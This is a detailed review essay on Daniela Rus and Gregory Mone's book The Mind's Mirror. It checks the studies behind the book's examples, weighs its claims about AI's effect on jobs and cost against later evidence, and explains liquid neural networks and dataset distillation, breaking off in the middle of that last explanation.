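# The Mind's Mirror (2024) by Daniela Rus and Gregory Mone: its case for AI, its view of the risks and its reception

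## The book, its authors and its case for AI's benefits

*The Mind's Mirror*, subtitled *Risk and Reward in the Age of AI*, is an introduction to artificial intelligence for general readers by Daniela Rus and Gregory Mone. W. W. Norton published the book, which is about 280 pages long, on 6 August 2024. Rus is a roboticist who directs the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Mone is a science writer. They argue that AI can extend a wide range of human abilities, that it also brings dangers, and that people can still steer it toward the benefits.

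Gordon and Shipps (2026), in *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize*, describe Rus's thirty years of work on robots that cope with conditions outside the laboratory. Her group helped build a swallowable origami robot that retrieves button batteries from a child's gut, and a fleet of small boats that join to form bridges. Mone is a former editor at *Popular Science* and has co-written four *New York Times* bestsellers, according to Blinkist's *The Mind's Mirror Book Summary*. Rus alone narrates the passage that Norton released as *An Excerpt from The Mind's Mirror*, writing in the first person, as a mother and a teacher, about her own students and projects.

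The book is a companion to *The Heart and the Chip*, Rus and Mone's book about robots, published earlier in 2024. The Kirkus review describes the new book as a turn to the artificial brains inside robots. Both books start from the same idea, which Rus explains in an extract from the first, *Robots aren’t magic, but they could give humans ‘superpowers’*. She compares robots to very advanced hammers, neither good nor bad in themselves, and expects the best results when people and machines work together. Her example is an experiment on images of lymph node cells, some of them cancerous. Machines had an error rate of 7.5%, trained humans 3.5%, and the two together 0.5%.

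That result is unusually good. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone and worse than the best human decision-makers. Whether a partnership helps seems to depend heavily on the task and on how people use the AI's advice.

The library catalogue record for *The Mind's Mirror* lists three parts. The first, Powers, has a chapter on each of the seven human abilities that Rus and Mone think AI strengthens: Speed, Knowledge, Insight, Creativity, Foresight, Mastery and Empathy. The second, Fundamentals, explains the technology under the headings Predicting, Generating, Optimizing and Deciding, followed by a "business interlude", a playbook for companies that want to adopt AI. The third is Stewardship, the book's word for guiding AI's development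 and use so that it benefits people and does less harm. Its six chapters begin with The Dark Side of Superpowers, which is about misuse. Two more cover technical and societal challenges, a fourth asks whether AI will take the reader's job, and the last two are What Now? and The Mind's Mirror. According to a reviewer on NetGalley, a site for advance copies, the book also has an appendix on the history of AI and the infrastructure behind it.

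Solventum's *AI talk* (2024), a column by the computer scientist V. Jagannathan, explains the book's title. AI has captured some aspects of human thinking and reasoning but has no self-awareness, feelings or morality. It is an incomplete reflection of the mind, and people can learn about their own minds by looking at it. Rus had similarly written in *The Heart and the Chip* that work on machines had deepened her understanding of human cognitive and creative powers.

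### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections. One reader's detailed notes on *The Mind's Mirror* describe a network that reads letters. Each picture is 20 by 20 pixels, so the first layer has 400 units, each taking in a number for the brightness of one pixel. The last layer has 26 units, one for each letter, and there are other layers in between. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly it passes on a signal, and each unit has a bias, which sets how easily it activates. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the connection's weight, adds up the results and the bias, and applies a simple function to the total before passing it on. Even with a single middle layer of 100 units, such a network has 42,600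 weights.

All these numbers start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. Training goes round a loop:

1. The program runs a labelled picture through the layers and gets a score for every letter.
2. It compares the scores with the right answer and computes an error.
3. It works back through the layers to find how much each weight and bias contributed to the error. This step is backpropagation.
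4. It shifts each number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. A weight w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small constant that sets the size of the step.

After many rounds of training, the early layers respond to edges and the later ones to lines and loops. The network is then judged by whether it can read letters that were not in its training set.

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody needs to label the text by hand, because the text itself supplies the right answer, the next word. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of "yellow", which tends to appear near "banana" and "sun". A model learns grammar and a good deal of meaning from regularities like this. A mechanism called self-attention weighs how much each word in the input matters in its context, which lets the model connect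 words that are far apart. Size also matters. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

A model at this stage can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They also ask people to rank its answers, and train it to give the kind that people rank highly. The model can then write and answer questions on request, as ChatGPT does.

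Rus's best-known contribution to the field is the liquid network, a small neural network, inspired by a worm's nervous system, whose units change how fast they respond according to their input. In the excerpt she traces it to a conversation on a morning run with a fellow researcher, Radu Grosu. She was complaining that the models in self-driving cars were enormous and that nobody could explain their bad decisions. They began talking about *C. elegans*, a worm that finds food, reproduces and hides from the rain with 302 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. Gordon and Shipps report that a liquid network can steer a vehicle through an unfamiliar environment with as few as 19 control neurons. Rus went on to co-found a company, Liquid AI, based on the research.

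### The seven powers

Blinkist's examples of the power of speed include faster writing, a quicker search for cancer compounds, and software that takes over medical coding, which is the work of turning clinical records into standard codes. The powers of knowledge and insight are linked. According to Kirkus Reviews, AI helps turn raw data into useful knowledge, and turning that knowledge into insight is the harder step.

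Blinkist's summary gives several examples of AI providing insight. MIT physicist Max Tegmark's "AI Physicist" works out the laws that govern simulated universes. Emmanuel Mignot's models at Stanford read sleep recordings about as well as experts do, and have linked certain sleep behaviours to Parkinson's disease. Dina Katabi's Emerald system at MIT uses wireless signals to track a patient's breathing and movement, and in preliminary results it detected early Parkinson's with up to 90% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate, because few people in the general population have the disease.

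Published accounts of the book give little detail on creativity and foresight. Kirkus Reviews mentions artistic uses under creativity and techniques for improving forecasting programs under foresight, but it names no specific example of either.

Publishers Weekly's review of *The Mind's Mirror* (2024) highlights a study of a tutoring program that adapted its lessons to pupils' engagement as they worked and helped narrow the achievement gap in one elementary school class. One class is limited evidence. Rus and Mone are themselves careful about AI's role in learning. Another reader's review paraphrases their sixth chapter, on mastery (learning a skill), as saying that AI supports learning but is no substitute for hard work.

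Empathy is unlike the other items on the list. The examples that readers of the book describe include a customer-service assistant, chatbot replies to patients, an attempt to decode sperm whale calls, and an MIT system whose assessments of depression in 142 patients came close to those of trained clinicians.

In some of these examples a person gets better at something, while in others the machine does the work and the person receives the result. Four of the studies behind the examples are easy to trace to the original papers, and they include both kinds.

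### The studies behind the examples

Noy and Zhang report the writing experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, and gave each person two short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups put the same effort into signing up. Professionals from the same occupations then graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

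On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40%. Quality rose by 18%. Blinkist reports that the professionals finished in half the time. That overstates the group average but may be close for people who used ChatGPT, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group never did, and Noy and Zhang treat their figures as a lower bound on the effect of use. Blinkist also reports that "less experienced" writers improved most in quality, but all the participants were experienced, and the ones who improved were those with low grades on the first task.

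The way people saved the time fits less well with the idea of a human power, because in this setting they mostly passed on what ChatGPT wrote. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited. Those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and those who edited longer did not get better grades. People who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output.

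Noy and Zhang expect smaller gains in ordinary offices because their tasks required no inside knowledge of a company or precise facts, and a short prompt could describe each one completely. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the experiment is a poor guide to what the tools can do now. Still, two months later 42% of the ChatGPT group were using it in their jobs, compared with 27% of the control group, which suggests that they found it useful even without a bonus at stake.

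Retellings have exaggerated the 30-day cancer search. Blinkist attributes it to researchers at the University of Toronto, and Publishers Weekly describes Canadian scientists synthesizing "a new cancer drug". Ren, Ding and colleagues reported the search in *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* (2023). Most of them worked for Insilico Medicine, which developed and sells the two AI platforms used in the study; one senior author was at Toronto.

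They started with the most common form of liver cancer. The first platform combined published research with molecular data from 1,133 diseased and 674 healthy samples, and ranked proteins that a drug might attack. The team chose CDK20, an enzyme that appears in excess in several cancers. No experimental structure of it was available, so they used a structure from AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They had to cut off one end, where AlphaFold's confidence was very low and which blocked the pocket where a drug would sit. The second platform then designed 8,918 molecules to fit the pocket, and the team selected seven to make and test. Thirty days after choosing the target, they had found one that bound to CDK20.

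The compound that existed on day 30 bound its target protein only weakly. Its binding constant, roughly the concentration at which half of the protein has a molecule attached, was 9.2 micromolar, and even at 6 micromolar it did not cut the enzyme's activity by half. Within another 30 days, a second round produced a compound that bound about 15 times more tightly. In laboratory dishes, this compound inhibited the growth of liver cancer cells at about an eighth of the concentration needed for a comparison cell line. Ren and colleagues report no tests in animals or patients, and suggest the compound could serve as a tool for studying what CDK20 does. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review from October 2026, still classes the work as a preclinical proof of concept.

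Most of the years in drug development come after this point, in refining a compound and testing it for safety and effect. Norton's jacket copy, with its phrase about discovering drugs "in days instead of years", blurs the difference between finding a promising compound and developing a drug. The team did get its first hit after making only seven compounds, which reduced the work, but nobody ran the same search by conventional methods for comparison, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

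Of the four studies, the customer-service one gives the strongest evidence about work, because it followed people through their ordinary shifts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. They had data on 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. In late 2020 the company began giving some of them an assistant, built on a GPT model, that suggested replies in real time. The data include 1,636 agents after they received it.

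Training places were scarce, so agents got the tool in different months, and the economists used these differences in timing to estimate its effect. Their equation treats an agent's output in a given month as the sum of the agent's usual level, whatever affected everyone that month, the effect of experience and, if the agent has the tool, an extra amount β, which is the effect they wanted to measure. The method accounts for the agents who got the tool being better to begin with, resolving 2.0 chats an hour compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. It is still less reliable than random assignment because managers decided who trained when.

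Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. The newest and least skilled gained about 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents got slightly faster, but their quality slipped slightly. The developers had trained the model on past chats, with those of top performers marked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it picked up habits that good agents could hardly put into words, and that other agents then learned these habits from the tool. This explanation fits the book's title better than anything else in these studies. During outages, when no suggestions appeared, agents still did better than they had before the tool arrived, which is decent evidence that they had gained mastery as well as speed.

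The link with empathy is that customers wrote more politely and asked for a supervisor less often. Customers never dealt with the AI; only the agents saw its suggestions, which they were free to ignore. The reader's notes are therefore wrong to explain the change by saying that customers talked to the AI first and it absorbed their frustration like a "buffer". The notes closely match Blinkist's wording in other places, so the error may come from a summary and not from Rus and Mone. Better replies are a likelier cause, because the developers had tuned the model to favour wording that expressed empathy.

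That study covered one company and lacked the data on wages and hiring needed to show the effect on jobs. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer trial that addressed the problem of who gets the tool by choosing users at random. The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave randomly selected chat agents an assistant that identifies the customer's problem and proposes a solution. Those agents finished chats sooner, and their customers gave higher ratings and were less often dissatisfied. The earlier study's raw data had shown no discernible difference in surveyed satisfaction.

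*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review from July 2026, describes the original comparison by Ayers and colleagues (2023) of physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions that patients had posted on a public forum. Licensed clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The reader's notes may refer to this study, but they list patients as the raters. That difference would matter a lot, because patients and doctors do not mean quite the same thing by empathy.

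Later work has largely filled this gap. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused 65 of the questions and asked 1,454 members of the American public to imagine themselves as the patient. They too found the chatbot more empathetic, by 3.25 to 2.60 on a five-point scale. The researchers also varied who readers thought had written the replies. A chatbot's reply scored 3.65 when readers thought a physician had written it and 3.30 when they knew a chatbot had. People seem to value, in part, the thought that a person made the effort. Trained coders also found the physicians' replies far more hurried, so some of the chatbot's lead may be because physicians had less time, not because they showed less feeling.

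Real patients have given mixed ratings. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024), by Armbruster and colleagues, 64 patients rated answers to 100 questions and scored ChatGPT well above expert physicians for empathy, 4.18 to 2.70. But in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a 2025 study of messages from people with cancer, a patient panel gave physicians and the chatbot the same median score for empathy, and the spread of scores slightly favoured the physicians. On messages that called for a medical decision, about half of the panel's ratings of the physicians' replies were "mostly trustworthy", compared with 12% for the chatbot's.

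## What the book says about jobs

Rus thinks AI will change most jobs slowly, without eliminating them. She gives her reasons in an excerpt from the book, which Fast Company Middle East published as *How to know if AI will steal your job*. Each job consists of many tasks, and AI is suited to automating only some of them. People can often do even those tasks more cheaply. New technology also creates new kinds of work.

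### From tasks to jobs

Rus judges which tasks suit AI using criteria from a 2017 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell. A good candidate has plenty of data to learn from, a clear goal and a way to measure success. A task is a poor candidate if it needs common sense, knowledge of the physical world, an explanation for each decision or skilled hands. She concludes that plumbers, electricians and carpenters "need not worry about automation in the slightest".

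Rus's main example is a small interior design firm. She lists ten tasks that AI could technically take over, including making mood boards, measuring rooms, finding furniture, suggesting layouts and tracking orders. Another six would be hard to automate: dealing with clients, coming up with the concept, respecting a client's culture, making ethical choices, solving unexpected problems and judging beauty. The designer hands over the routine work and has more time for the rest.

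This account is reasonable for one designer, but it doesn't show how many designers the firm will employ. Rus cites Matt Welsh, a startup founder who estimated that AI coding tools made his programmers 30–40% more productive, and who was not laying anyone off. A company that wanted the same amount of software from such a team would need 23–29% fewer programmers. If lower costs brought in enough new business, it might need more of them. The effect on employment therefore depends on how much demand grows, which can't be worked out from a list of tasks. Rus asks whether the gains will go to workers as higher wages or to companies that cut staff, but leaves the question open. She also worries that small firms will be unable to invest in AI and will fall further behind large ones.

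### Can AI produce anything new?

Rus writes that AI can draw up designs, but that these are only "the average of the world's knowledge" and contain nothing new. As a general claim about AI, this is now wrong. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the problem had been open since the late 1970s.

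The result concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products, some added and some subtracted, and there are fast ways to calculate it. The permanent is the same sum with every product added. The proofs show that the permanent has no fast method, because the number of additions and multiplications required must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Nobody had known how to prove this, so the models cannot have found the proof by averaging what people had already written. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

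Mathematics meets Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criteria far better than interior design does. A proof is either right or wrong, while clients, as Rus points out, rarely know exactly what they want. She could still be right that AI's designs are dull, but she would need a different reason for thinking so.

### The bakery and the cost of automation

Rus's argument that change will be slow relies on the work of Neil Thompson, a colleague at MIT, and his example of a small bakery. In her telling, six bakers could save $14,000 a year by letting an AI vision system inspect the loaves, but the system might cost more than $1.7 million to install and nearly $250,000 a year to maintain.

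The example comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study by Thompson's group, and Rus changes some details. The original bakery has five bakers, who check ingredients for spoilage. Each earns $48,000 a year and spends about 6% of the job on this, so the checks cost 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or roughly $14,000 a year. The exact cost figures, $1,765,000 and $242,840, come from an unrelated engineering project on predicting time series, which the researchers used as a stand-in for every vision system they modelled.

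None of this makes the system worth buying for the bakery. Maintenance alone costs 17 times what the system saves, so the owner would lose about $229,000 a year even if installation were free.

The system could pay for itself if enough bakeries shared it. Suppose that it serves identical bakeries for five years, that each saves the full $14,000 a year, and that adding a bakery costs nothing. The total cost is $1,765,000 + 5 × $242,840 = $2,979,200, and each bakery saves $70,000. Dividing the total cost by the savings per bakery gives 42.6, so 43 bakeries would make a small profit. Discounting future costs and savings by 5% a year, as Svanberg and colleagues do, raises the number to about 45. They also describe a "bare-bones" system that costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain, which 12 bakeries could pay for. Real numbers would be higher because every shop needs cameras and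 support, and because the work saved at each is less than a third of one baker's job, so the owner can't easily lay anyone off. A supplier would still need only a few dozen customers.

The alternative is for the system to get cheaper. For a single bakery to break even, the whole cost has to fall by a factor of about 43. That would take about 36 years if costs fell by 10% a year, 17 years at 20%, and five and a half years at 50%. Rus acknowledges that rapidly falling costs would speed up automation. She thinks a slow fall is more likely, and her forecast that automation will take "decades, not months" depends on that judgement.

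Svanberg and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the whole American economy. They identified 420 vision tasks, meaning work tasks that involve looking at things, asked people who knew the jobs how accurate a system would have to be to do them, and estimated what that system would cost. They then assumed that a firm would automate a task only if the system cost less than the workers' time. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming, and firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that make up 23% of that pay, or about 0.4% of all pay. The 23% rises to 49% with the bare-bones system, and to 88% if a single system could do each task for the entire country.

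The researchers doubted that sharing on this scale would come quickly, because selling to many separate firms is expensive and firms guard their data. In their simulations, half of the vision work would be cost-effective to automate by 2026 if costs fell 50% a year, but the share would still be less than half by 2042 if costs fell 10% a year.

A large language model is close to the shared system in this calculation, because its developer pays for the training once and sells the same model to all its customers. Svanberg and colleagues expected their economics to apply to language too, since firms would still have to adapt models to their own products. But they conceded that language skills carry over between settings much better than vision does. Rus therefore bases a forecast about AI in general on computer vision, where sharing a system is unusually hard.

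Thompson's group has since published a refined model in which firms can automate part of a task (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). Each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before, so a firm stops when the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves, and people do the rest. For firms acting alone, it is economical to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the wages spent on vision tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. (The earlier 23% came from a different model, so the drop does not mean that AI became more expensive.) The finding on partial automation supports Rus's picture of people and machines dividing up the work. When firms share systems, however, it is economical to automate far more tasks, and the systems typically do most of each one.

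Cost has not stopped firms from using generative AI. In a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais for the Banque de France, two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using it, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. So far, Rus has been right that AI would not cause sudden mass unemployment.

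Young workers have done worse. Since 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do the work for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid.

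The finding shows where the argument from tasks to jobs is weak. A firm can automate some tasks without laying anyone off, then not replace the next junior who leaves. A junior might do many of the tasks that Rus lists as automatable at the design firm, such as sourcing furniture and tracking orders.

Whether AI caused the gap is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study does not establish a cause. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT came out, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that firms adopted AI too late and too little for AI to explain the early decline. The business version of ChatGPT came out in August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large American businesses surveyed planned to use AI in production within six months, and by the third quarter of 2025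 adoption had reached only 12%.

This is a strong objection to blaming AI for what happened in 2022 and 2023, but it is weaker for later years, because the gap kept widening through mid-2026 as the tools improved. Surveys of firms may also miss employees who use AI on their own initiative, and close to half of American workers use it. Economists at the European Central Bank find similarly mixed evidence in American data. Between 2019 and 2025, jobs at high risk of replacement by AI grew by about 15 percentage points less than jobs at low risk. That period starts well before ChatGPT, but the effect accelerated after its release.

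The French evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) gives a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Fewer contracts are ending as well, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. People who already have work seem to be staying in their jobs, while newcomers find it harder to get hired.

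Canada is the main counterexample. A Statistics Canada study found that AI is not necessarily to blame for young people's trouble finding work (CityNews Toronto, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). An earlier analysis by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI (summarized in Academica, *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*). Growth was weaker for young people, but also for people without a degree. A general slump in hiring would fit these results better than AI.

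On this evidence, "not months" was correct. Less than four years of data is too little to judge "decades", but young people looking for a first office job may already have felt the effects.

### New jobs and good jobs

Rus ends with the new jobs that technology creates. She credits the MIT economist David Autor with a study showing that technology drove 85% of employment growth over the last eighty years, and that 60% of today's workers have jobs that did not exist in 1940. She advises people early in their careers to learn the AI tools of their field.

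The figures are good evidence against the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. They are less reassuring for an individual worker, because an eighty-year total does not show how long people waited for the new jobs, whether those who lost the old jobs got them, or how much the new jobs paid. The technologies of that period also left people plenty of work that machines could not do, and AI may leave them less.

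In an interview at the World Government Summit in Dubai, reported in Futurism's *Jobs Are Going Extinct. But That Doesn’t Mean We Have To*, Rus said she was not worried about the number of jobs but about "whether we will have enough good jobs". She gave the example of satellite navigation, which she said had let people drive a taxi without knowing the streets, so more people could do the work and wages fell.

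Li and colleagues summarize a theory by Autor and Thompson that explains the taxi case. If a machine takes over the part of a job that needs little expertise, the remaining work is more skilled, so wages rise and fewer people can do it. If the machine takes over the expert part, wages fall and more people can do the job. Rus's interior designer fits the first case, because AI does the routine work and leaves the judgement to the designer. A designer whose clients were happy with AI's concepts would fit the second.

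Rus still expects judgement to remain with people. At an MIT forum in June 2026, she said that the role of the human "as the decider, as the person with good judgment" remains very important (Daniel, 2026, *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*). The payroll data are compatible with that, since employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has not fallen. But people usually develop good judgement through years of simpler work, and employers in the United States and France are hiring fewer young people into the occupations where AI can do much of that work.

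## The risks the book lists and the remedies it offers

The third part of *The Mind's Mirror* opens with misuse, the use of AI for harmful ends, then covers technical faults and harms to society. Job losses are the last danger the book discusses. A reviewer on NetGalley lists the technical faults as training data, complexity, security, reliability and bias, and the social harms as privacy, intellectual property, controls, overreliance and misinformation.

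### Misuse

Rus and Mone title their first chapter on risk "The Dark Side of Superpowers" because the abilities AI strengthens are as useful to wrongdoers as to anyone else. The AI assistance that shortened Noy and Zhang's writing tasks would also make fraudulent emails faster to write. According to Solventum, the threats in this part of the book range from deepfakes (fabricated pictures or recordings of real people) to the faster creation of weapons of mass destruction.

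Unlike the other risks on the list, misuse can happen even when the technology works properly. A cheaper and more accurate model is also more useful to a criminal. Most of the technical remedies that reviewers describe therefore do nothing to prevent misuse. One of them, making models small enough to run on a phone, could make it worse, because the developer can no longer see what people do with the model.

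### Data, size and cost

A large language model needs a huge amount of text, and Solventum stresses that the text must also be good and that developers should be open about where they got it. For self-driving cars, the review mentions one remedy, an MIT simulator called VISTA that generates training data, including rare events that a car might not encounter in years of ordinary driving. This suits driving because engineers can simulate a near-collision as often as they like, but it doesn't address where a language model's text came from.

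Only a handful of technology companies can afford to train the largest models, which also have a large carbon footprint. The review names two companies with roots in Rus's laboratory that have worked on these problems. MosaicML, now part of Databricks, built efficient models for specific tasks, and Liquid AI aims to make language models cheaper to run. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation.

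### Liquid networks

Opacity is the fault Rus has worked on most directly. Her remedy is the liquid network, which grew out of a conversation with Radu Grosu about a worm with 302 neurons. She told him that the models in self-driving cars were hard to explain and came with no guarantee of how they would perform.

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, set out the mathematics; Rus and Grosu are both co-authors. Each unit follows this equation:

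dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I, t, θ)]·x + f(x, I, t, θ)·A

- x is the unit's state, a number that plays the part of a nerve cell's voltage, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes over time t.
- I is the input.
- τ is the time constant, which sets how slowly the state fades to zero when no signal arrives.
- f is a neural network whose output depends on the input and the current state.
- θ stands for the weights and biases of f, which training adjusts.
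- A is a further trained number, the level towards which incoming signals pull the state.

The equation is easier to read in the form dx/dt = −x/τ + f·(A − x). The first term is a leak that pulls the state x towards zero. The second pulls x towards A, and f sets the strength of that pull. Biologists use equations of much the same form to model non-spiking nerve cells in small animals.

Collecting the terms in x gives the unit's time constant at any moment, τ/(1 + τf). If τ is one second and f is 0.25, the time constant is 0.8 seconds and the unit settles at 20% of A. If a strong signal raises f to 9, the time constant drops to 0.1 seconds and the unit settles at 90% of A. A liquid unit therefore reacts faster to strong signals than to weak ones, whereas a unit in an older type of continuous-time network keeps the same time constant whatever it receives.

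Hasani and colleagues also proved that the state and the time constant stay within fixed bounds, even if the input grows without limit. Many networks lack this guarantee. But it covers only the values inside the network, so a car can still leave the road while every unit in its controller stays within bounds.

The main practical drawback is speed, because a computer has to solve the equation in many small steps. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of related models, describes a later version that replaces these steps with an approximate formula. This version matches the original's accuracy with far less computation.

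### The driving experiment

The group's best-known test of the idea was steering a car. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-part system. A convolutional network, a standard type for images, reduces each camera frame to 32 numbers. A controller of 19 liquid neurons with 253 connections then turns these into a steering command. Its layout loosely follows the worm's nervous system, and most of the possible connections are missing. Signals pass from sensory neurons to interneurons, then to command neurons, which also feed back into one another, and finally to the motor output.

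The researchers began with about five hours of recordings of people driving around Boston in dry, wet and snowy weather. They divided the recordings into ten parts, trained each network on nine of them and compared its steering with the human driver's on the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. The average squared error was 3.22 for the 19-neuron system, 3.17 for the best competitor (a 64-unit network with a longer memory) and 4.28 for a purely convolutional network. Results varied so much from one part to another that these gaps mean little.

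The difference in size is much clearer. Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020) reports that the whole system is 63 times smaller than the convolutional network. The worm-like layout also seems to matter. When the researchers wired the same 19 neurons at random, or connected them all to one another, the error rose to about 5.2, although those results varied widely too.

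They then had the networks steer a Toyota Prius around a private track at a steady 16 km/h. Each network had learned from 94 minutes of human driving on that track. Each drove five normal laps, then two laps at each of three levels of random noise in the camera image. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and counted a crash. As the noise increased, the 19-neuron system stayed on the road better than the others, while the 64-unit network, which had done best on the recordings, drove off the road.

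Lechner says in Yale Scientific's *The Power of Simplicity* that a network with a long memory picks up coincidences in its training data. If a left turn happened to follow every red car, the network would learn to predict a left turn after a red car. The liquid controller has "some memory, but not too much", which is about what lane-keeping needs.

The road test was small, and the noise was artificial. At its highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.55 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, far worse than a working camera would produce. It also changed each pixel independently, unlike fog or glare. No network trained only on the Boston roads drove well on the track, which was narrower and had no lane markings. The experiment is good evidence that a tiny controller can keep a lane it has practised, but only weakly supports the claim that it can cope with an unfamiliar road.

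### Can people read the network?

In *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, published by Rus's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, Ramin Hasani says that the researchers could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. This is plausible because the system has only 19 neurons. The researchers could plot each neuron's activity on a map of the track and see, for instance, whether it rose on left-hand bends.

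The claim is much less convincing for the system as a whole. Only about 1,000 of its roughly 75,000 adjustable numbers belong to the 19 neurons. The rest are in the image network, which supplies the controller's information about the road. To study that part, the researchers mapped which areas of the picture most affected its output. Published accounts of the result differ. According to MIT CSAIL, the system was the only AI system that concentrated on the curbside and the horizon. Yale Scientific reports that it concentrated on the horizon, while the other networks concentrated on the curbside.

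Still, the experiment shows that engineers can sometimes avoid opaque systems. For one narrow task, they may be able to build a controller small enough to inspect, with little or no loss of accuracy. That would be valuable when someone needs to find out why a car or drone crashed.

The 19-neuron controller does not show how to explain a large language model. It is readable because it is small and sparsely wired, and because its only output is a steering command, which a researcher can compare with each neuron. GPT-3 has more than 160 million times as many adjustable numbers, and it can write about almost anything, so there is no single quantity to compare its units with. Nobody could shrink it to 19 neurons either, because a language model has to store a vast amount of information about language and the world.

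Liquid AI, which Rus co-founded, sells models based on this research, but nobody can follow them neuron by neuron. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* calls the design of the company's LFM2 models "liquid-inspired" and puts their size at 350 million to 8.3 billion adjustable numbers. The smallest has more than 300,000 times as many as the driving controller. GBH's *Full Interview* describes the company's models as energy-efficient and able to run on people's own devices, and they may well be a good answer to the problem of cost. Rus has a commercial interest in this remedy.

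### Dataset distillation

Kirkus Reviews (2024) reports that Rus and Mone suggest "data distillation" as a protection against hackers. The review describes it as finding the common features of a dataset and building a new dataset from them. This is almost certainly dataset distillation, a technique Rus has worked on. *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (2023) lists a 2022 paper on it that she wrote with Noel Loo, Ramin Hasani and Alexander Amini.

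It is a different technique from training a small model on a large one's outputs, though both go by the name of distillation. That method produces a smaller model. Dataset distillation produces a smaller set of training data, and in its original form it works like this:

1. The program starts with a few artificial examples, such as images.
2. It trains a neural network on them.
3. It measures the network's error E on the real data.
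4. It works back to find how much each pixel of the artificial images contributed to that error, and shifts the pixel slightly. A pixel value s becomes s − η·∂E/∂s, where η is a small constant.

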